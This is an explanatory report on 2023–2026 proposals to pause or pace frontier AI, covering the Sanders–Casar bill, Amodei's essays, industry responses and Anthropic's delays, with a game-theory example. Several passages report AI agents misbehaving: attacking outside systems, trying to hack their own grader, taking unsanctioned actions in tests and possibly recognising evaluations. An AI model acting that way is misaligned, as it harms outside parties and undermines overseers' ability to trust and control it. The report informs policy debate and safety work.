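# Whether to pause AI development until guardrails exist, and what the public thinks of higher-risk uses

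## What would it mean to pause AI development until guardrails exist?

A pause in AI development is a temporary halt to building AI systems above some level of capability until a stated condition is met. Proposals for a pause concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can build. "Guardrails" loosely means the rules and safeguards that people want in place first, such as required testing, outside audits, human oversight, and the power to block a release. An open letter brought the idea of a pause to a wide public in March 2023. The idea returned in 2026 in a bill from members of Congress and in arguments by AI companies' staff and leaders. By then, people were using "pause" for several quite different plans.

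### How companies make a frontier model, and where the work could stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good outputs, testing it between rounds until it meets their specifications. They next build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and content filters. Developers then deploy the system, either inside the company or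 to customers. Finally, they monitor and update it, often through further training that doesn't repeat the expensive pre-training.

The stages overlap, and a company may use a new model internally while outsiders know very little about it. That matters more than it used to, because companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so even an unreleased model can speed up development.

Work could stop at almost any of these points, or before them. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in March 2026 to halt data center construction, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to the announcement reproduced in the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The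 delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it pursues what its makers intend) and the security around its weights. A third option is a waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research. A government could also allow all of these steps and block only the model's release.

The stage at which development is paused can matter more than the length of the pause. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared two of these measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the group's model, delaying pre-training by six weeks while other research continued pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because a company whose researchers and chips stay busy loses little when one training run starts late. A 14-day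 wait before each new model is used in AI research, applied throughout the period of fastest progress, pushed back the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Both estimates come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty.

### Pause, slowdown, ban, hold

A pause stops some part of development and later lets it resume. A slowdown, which its supporters usually call pacing, continues development at a deliberately reduced rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports pacing but opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. It does not mean halting training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic's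 own six-week delay blurs the distinction, because it is a temporary halt to one stage of work by a company whose chief executive rejects pauses.

The line between pausing and pacing is blurry in theory too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level get built within a given jurisdiction. On that definition, a pause is the slowest possible pace. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht distinguishes the two more sharply. He says a pause means stopping and then resuming, perhaps from a worse position, whereas pacing means choosing a speed. But he adds that no one yet knows how pacing would work in practice. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calls both "capability restraint". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026),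 he separates it from progress in making AI safe and from the ability to measure risk. The separation is useful because a pause supplies only restraint, and somebody still has to do the safety work while it lasts.

A ban has no set end, and most proposals for one cover only superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. People confuse bans with pauses partly because one bill can contain both. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would permanently prohibit superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced development, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range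 of tasks. Read literally, that definition might include systems close to those already on sale, in which case the ban would cover much of what the pause is meant to cover.

A hold on release or on particular uses would still allow training. A company could build a model but would need approval to sell it, or customers would be barred from using it for certain decisions. The Sanders–Casar bill includes a hold on release in addition to its pause, so advanced systems would still need federal approval before deployment once the pause ended. Someone who favours "stopping AI until it is safe" could mean any of these four measures, which would restrict different people for very different lengths of time.

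### Five choices that define a pause

Defining a pause means deciding which systems it covers, who must comply, what starts it, what ends it, and who checks compliance.

A pause needs a measurable threshold to define its **coverage**. The usual candidate has been the amount of computation used in a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a rule about large training runs could leave those methods unrestricted. The alternative is to base the threshold on what a system can do. The Sanders–Casar bill does this with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, which include the capacity to deceive humans or to help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Capabilities are closer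 to what people worry about, but a company may discover them only after it has trained the model.

A pause could cover anything from one company to every developer in the world. A national law would bind only firms within its jurisdiction, so foreign rivals could keep developing AI.

**The start** of a pause can be a date or a trigger. Several companies have at some point promised to stop if their models outpaced their safeguards. Sanders's Senate office has collected such statements: Meta would "stop development", OpenAI would "halt further development", and Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment. The office also complains that none of them took meaningful steps to keep these promises. Such a trigger is weak because the company bound by it also decides whether it has been met.

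**Checking** could be the job of a government department or of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a company. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on research into new capabilities and would slow down by reducing that share. The same disclosures could help verify a pause, since a company that claimed to have stopped would have to show how it was using its chips.

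### When do guardrails "exist"?

The remaining choice is when the pause ends. A pause "until guardrails exist" differs from a fixed-term pause because nobody knows in advance how long it will last. It can also mean very different things depending on what counts as a guardrail.

If the guardrail is a law, Congress decides when the pause ends. Sanders's data-center moratorium, for example, would run until Congress passed AI legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people". Congress could end the moratorium within weeks by passing a weak law, or never end it because the two chambers can't agree, and neither outcome would depend on whether anyone had learned to make AI safer.

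Requiring a working regulator is a more demanding condition. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would last until a new federal agency was "up and running" and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models, so the wait would begin when the act passed. The agency would need money and staff who understand frontier models. A government that disliked the rules could prolong the pause by neglecting the agency.

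If the guardrail is a safety test, the pause ends separately for each model that passes. In one popular version, the company must present a safety case, a reasoned argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, development halts until the company addresses their concerns. Alek Westover, also of the AI Futures Project, objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. If Westover is right, strict auditors would never lift the halt. Westover instead expects auditors to approve dangerous models under pressure, letting companies continue with the auditors' endorsement.

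Scientific consensus is the hardest condition to meet, and it is even hard to tell when it has been met. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter, calls for a prohibition on development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, together with strong public buy-in. Five Nobel laureates signed the letter, by the AI Safety Newsletter's count. No existing body could declare that there is either consensus or buy-in. While experts remain this divided, requiring consensus has much the same effect as a ban.

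Survey questions have the same ambiguity. A poll sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), asked Americans about an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Meeting that condition would require evidence of safety, and a new law or agency would not be enough. Someone could want a pause until AI is proven safe but not a pause until regulations exist, or the reverse.

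### The 2023 open letter

The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), shows how much the five choices matter. It was published on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and its staff wrote the letter in consultation with outside experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter has 31,810 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

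The letter called for a pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not say how to measure power. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, suggested a threshold of training computation and said that other research, and products already on the market, could continue. The pause was to start immediately and cover all AI labs, or at least "all key actors", which in practice meant very few companies. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

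The letter called for a pause of at least six months. During that time, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The institute conceded in its FAQ that all this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". So the most famous call for a pause was, strictly, a request for time to begin work on guardrails, not a call to pause until they existed. The letter said the pause should be "verifiable" but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how verification would work.

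No company paused. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, which suggests that a six-month halt might have made little difference to the leading developer even if it had agreed. When the six months ran out, the institute could point to congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. But its own press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), also quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the signatories, as saying, "No new laws have passed." By then the institute was recommending a hold on release, under which developers would need a licence to deploy a system and could get one only by showing that the system was safe.

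Amodei later judged that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He likens it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would be well worth having. A draft Senate bill from March 2026, published by Sanders's Senate office (2026), quotes the letter's central demand at length.

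### Two meanings of "higher-risk"

In this debate, "higher-risk AI" can mean a more capable model, which might act outside human control or help someone build a weapon, whatever its owner intended it for. It can also mean a more consequential use, such as in hiring, lending, parole, medical care or policing, where an error or abuse can seriously harm a person.

The power of an AI system often doesn't match the risk of its use. A simple scoring program that advises a parole board is a higher-risk use of a weak system, while a frontier model drafting a birthday message is a general use of a powerful one. In its 2023 FAQ, the institute acknowledged that AI systems "of any capacity" can cause harms such as discrimination. A pause on frontier development would not stop the parole program, nor would a rule against automated parole decisions delay the next frontier model. Laws that classify AI by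 risk mostly do so according to its use, though the European Union's AI Act also has a category for general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm.

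## Who has proposed a pause or a slowdown, and what have companies done?

Nearly all the proposals made in 2025 and 2026 concern the most capable models, whatever people use them for. They differ mainly in who would have to comply. A petition and a bill would bind every developer within their scope, while company leaders have mostly offered plans that bind only their own firm and that the firm can drop when it chooses.

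### A prohibition until scientists agree

The Statement on Superintelligence appeared in October 2025. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Sanders's data center bill cites the statement's one-sentence call for a prohibition alongside the 2023 pause letter, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

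The sentence has no start date, technical threshold or means of enforcement. It also does not restrict current work. A company could keep training larger models until somebody decided that the next one would be superintelligent, and nobody is responsible for making that decision.

A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed a draft treaty with a similar aim. The treaty would postpone superintelligence until developers had worked out and put in place proper safeguards, which the drafters think could take decades. They concede that governments won't adopt it right away.

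### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His March bill, S. 4214 (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026), targeted data centers, while the September bill targets AI models.

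The bill sets different thresholds for the pause and the ban. The pause covers "advanced" systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Outside estimates put GPT-4, a 2023 model, at about twice that figure, so the pause would cover systems well below the current frontier. Roll Call reported that Casar nevertheless stressed that it would not stop all AI, and that he said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

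The permanent ban depends on what a system can do. According to Stan, the bill's text defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. That is narrower than the "match or exceed" wording in the sponsors' short summary. It is less clear whether the ban covers systems that show "precursor characteristics". Casar described such systems as banned, according to Roll Call, but Stan reports that the sponsors' longer summary treats one of these characteristics, a system's ability to alter how it works, only as a warning sign.

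The pause would start immediately and last until the new agency, a Department of Artificial Intelligence, was fully staffed and had its rules in place. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department and would have to submit plans before developing a system.

Individuals who violated the bill's rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence built anyway. Outside the United States, the bill could only direct the government to seek agreements and use tools such as export controls. Casar acknowledged that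 some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Common Dreams reported a poll in which 68% of likely voters backed the proposal. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but withheld its endorsement and asked for "a more measured approach".

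The bill had no number when the sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it, this time under a Democratic majority.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his plan on 12 September, after the bill was announced but before its text was released. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack the program that was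 grading them. Amodei thinks the damage was small only because the agents' abilities were limited. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

In the first step of Amodei's plan, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who would examine both the training process and the finished model and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some of this is "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, since rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. In the last step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify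 compliance. Amodei would keep export controls on China in the meantime.

The September plan has no threshold or end date, and Anthropic's own promise was the only part that anyone had to carry out. His November essay is more specific. It outlines legislation based on five principles. One would let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Another would limit the speed of self-improvement by making a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

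Amodei also compared two ways for a government to slow frontier AI development, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block new models until their safeguards catch up. He is open to both but prefers blocking, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He rejects a general pause, but suggested that new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause on a particular model is warranted.

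The AI Futures Project wants to start with a US pause, a step Amodei would rather avoid. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a purely domestic plan can't be enough.

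The table sets out the statement, the bill and Amodei's September plan.

| Proposal | What it covers | When it starts | When it ends | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence | No date given | Broad scientific consensus on safety, plus strong public buy-in | None specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | Systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | On enactment | When the new department has its staff and rules | Prison for individuals, "corporate death penalty" for companies |
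| Sanders–Casar bill: ban | Superintelligence | On enactment | Never | As above, plus supervised destruction of the system |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Frontier companies, in democracies and then worldwide | Evaluators at Anthropic immediately; the rest once others agree | No end given | Evaluators check and report; governments would have to compel |

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

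The heads of three rival companies praised Amodei's essay within days of its publication. None endorsed a pause, and only Sam Altman of OpenAI promised a specific action.

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same". Altman also supported pacing, but not stopping. He wrote that AI progress would stay rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring are worth the real burden they impose. OpenAI had gone slightly further a few days before the essay appeared. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". That commits OpenAI to lobbying for a mechanism but still lets it set its own pace.

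Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his own idea differs from Amodei's. In an interview that summer, Musk had suggested that competitors get a week or two to review each new model, since they understand the technology and have an incentive to keep one another honest. He doubted that a government official without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release, a job the Sanders–Casar bill would give to officials.

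Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed working through but "the direction is correct". He had already proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would design tests in areas relevant to national security and probably need industry money to attract good staff and pay for computing power.

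Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but objected to a few companies controlling the process. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rejected a coordinated slowdown.

### What the employees asked for

Staff at the leading laboratories had issued a public statement called Pacing the Frontier earlier, in July 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures from frontier-company employees and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it.

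The signatories start from the companies' own belief that they may be close to automating AI research. They want the US government to support joint work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted by Lifland and colleagues. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they don't ask for a stop or a pause. They argue that no single company or country can slow things down alone, so someone has to build the means to do it together. They leave open whether and when to use those means, which probably helps explain why so many people who disagree about pausing signed the same text.

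### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also disliked the name "artificial intelligence", which to him suggested something fake, and announced that he would say "superintelligence" instead. "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title therefore just means AI, and the accord is unrelated to the proposals to ban superintelligence.

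Six firms signed a voluntary safety accord, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the White House meeting. They agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules, although the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation.

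Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei is more favorable and thinks the accord's recommended steps are similar to his embedded evaluators. Both descriptions fit the accord. Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks before, but they were able to join because the accord doesn't call for anyone to slow down. A board can learn from an audit that a model is dangerous, but under the accord the company still decides what to do about it.

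### Anthropic's promise to hold back

Anthropic had once promised more in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of stronger models to the strength of its safeguards. If the technology outpaced those safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Sanders and Casar quoted this line against the company in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

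In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which dropped the commitment to halt development unilaterally. The company would now delay development if its leaders judged both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on.

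That argument about competition is reasonable, but the 2023 promise was supposed to hold despite it. Inadequate safeguards were enough to trigger a halt under the old policy, whereas a company in a close race can always avoid one under the new policy by saying that it isn't clearly ahead. Amodei said in November that Anthropic would also stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, though Anthropic itself would judge that too.

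### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Amodei announced several restraints at once, and some news reports confused them with one another. One was a six-week delay to pre-training, which affects a model that does not exist yet. CyberScoop, for example, treated it as a delay to the release of a finished model.

Amodei said Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He said no incident prompted the decision, and that the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic had promised something similar in the 2023 policy, but now it was acting by choice. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates the effect on dangerous capabilities at a few days.

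Separately, Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company will resume releases when it has improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Amodei said the classifiers had fallen short of the standard that more capable models require. He also disclosed that the company had delayed its own staff's full use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Outsiders rarely hear about such internal restrictions, which directly affect how fast a company can use one model to build the next.

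Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone.

Staff moves may matter as much as any of the dates, because a research team that has lost its senior people takes longer to recover than a training run, which can start again the day a delay ends. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

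Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this hurts Anthropic. Its shares rose about 7% at the market open after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect much damage. On the forum post by StanislavKrym, one commenter asked whether the company had simply finished pre-training one group of models and would now use its computing power for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an insider would blow the whistle. Neither commenter had any evidence. Settling the question would require records of how Anthropic used its chips over those weeks, which an embedded evaluator could ask to see.

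In September, around the time Amodei was calling for outside scrutiny, Anthropic chose not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, White reported. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic that month, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. In November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

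### Evaluators inside the companies

The September plan has progressed furthest on embedded evaluators. Amodei said they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, SecureBio, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI committed to a similar arrangement in September, and Amodei wants the law to require one at every frontier company.

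These arrangements give outsiders a view of training that they didn't have in 2023, when nobody could say how a pause would be verified. But the evaluators can't stop a training run. If they find something alarming, they can only report it and rely on the company, the public or a regulator to act. They also have access only because the companies invited them, and no law yet prevents a company from withdrawing the invitation.

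### What rivals have and haven't matched

OpenAI has promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. By early December, no rival had announced an equivalent delay to pre-training or a 14-day wait before using new models in research. Musk and Hassabis praised Amodei's direction in September but did not promise evaluators of their own. The accord, with its audits and board oversight, was the main new commitment from Google, xAI and Meta that autumn.

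Companies kept releasing new models. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The company followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced its pause on general releases.

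Launch dates are an imperfect measure of restraint. A company may decide to train a model months before releasing it, and frequent small releases can add up to less progress than one large one. Most of the autumn's models were probably well into development when Amodei wrote his first essay. A slowdown that began in September would show up in models released in 2027, and so far only Anthropic has said publicly that it has delayed one of those.

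## What is the case for pausing before the rules exist?

Supporters of a pause doubt that lawmakers would write the rules in time if AI development continued. Amodei opposes a pause but shares that doubt. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. AI models, meanwhile, took four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

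Cars, aircraft and the internet all spread before governments had worked out how to regulate them, so slow lawmaking can't justify a pause by itself. Supporters of a pause have to explain what makes AI different, and they offer four independent arguments.

### Is safety work falling behind?

The most common argument has three premises:

1. Companies are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it.
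2. A sufficiently capable model outside human control could cause a catastrophe.
3. Holding capabilities back would let safety work catch up.

If all three are true, companies should hold capabilities back.

The evidence that development has sped up is fairly good, though it comes mostly from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. The evaluators, who had access to a large amount of private data, would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development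 amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out the awkward timing, since Amodei was calling for a slowdown in the same months.

Five days after METR published its estimate, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The forecasters all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

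The group got a date of July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment, and mid-2028 by extending staff reports of how much AI helps them. Its full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. The rough agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the dates should be later.

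Speed would matter less if developers could show that their models were safe. In October, METR staff assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

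This is probably the best evidence for the argument. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, they become less safe as they get stronger, and companies are strengthening them quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that they recognise tests more often. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", and models now score so high on its best task-based tests of research ability that the tests are little use for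 measuring how much stronger the next model is.

The incidents of 2026 showed that misaligned behaviour can reach the outside world. In the worst, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets, and by Amodei's account individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. In a separate UK government test, a Claude model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Claude models also broke into real outside systems on four other occasions, during tests that a contractor had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates one of these break-ins to January, but the company didn't find it until August because its first search missed the relevant records.

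In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier documents about its models but had not fixed them. However, the models were running without the cyber safeguards that released versions have, and a later search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe.

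All this supports the first premise and makes the second more plausible. The third is harder to establish. AI that speeds up capabilities research might also speed up safety research, in which case a halt would deprive safety researchers of better assistants. Lifland, who wants a pause, calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous", but if those plans worked, the gap could close without a pause.

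### Why no company stops on its own

The second argument is that even if the danger is real, a careful company has reason not to slow down alone. It would fall behind its rivals, and the danger would remain because they would keep going. Every company can therefore prefer a joint slowdown and still race, so only a rule that binds all of them will work.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how this happens. Two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 10. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 9 and the slower company gets 1. Each company that races also imposes an expected loss of 3 on both companies, because a disaster would hurt the whole industry.

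| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

A is better off racing whatever B does. Racing gives A 6 instead of 5 if B slows, and −1 instead of −2 if B races. B faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and end up with −1, although each would have had 5 if both had slowed.

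Suppose that a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races. Racing alone then brings 4, less than the 5 from slowing. Racing against a racer brings −3, worse than the −2 from slowing. Both companies therefore slow down, and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, because without a penalty racing gains a company exactly 1, whatever the other company does. But if inspectors catch only half of the violators, the penalty has to exceed 2, which is one reason so many pause proposals depend on verification.

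The example also shows how a company can sincerely support a law that slows everyone while refusing to slow down alone, which is roughly Anthropic's position. However, the trap exists only when companies are moderately worried. If each company thought its own racing would harm it by more than 4, it would slow down whatever its rival did, and companies that racing didn't harm at all would gain nothing from a joint slowdown. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else, which may be the better reason for a law.

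Real companies feel the pressure in the example. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge called the commercial pressure "unbearable" in The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the safety advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints against Anthropic, which includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that some of the items, including this one, could have been handled better, but he defended the strategy of staying at the frontier.

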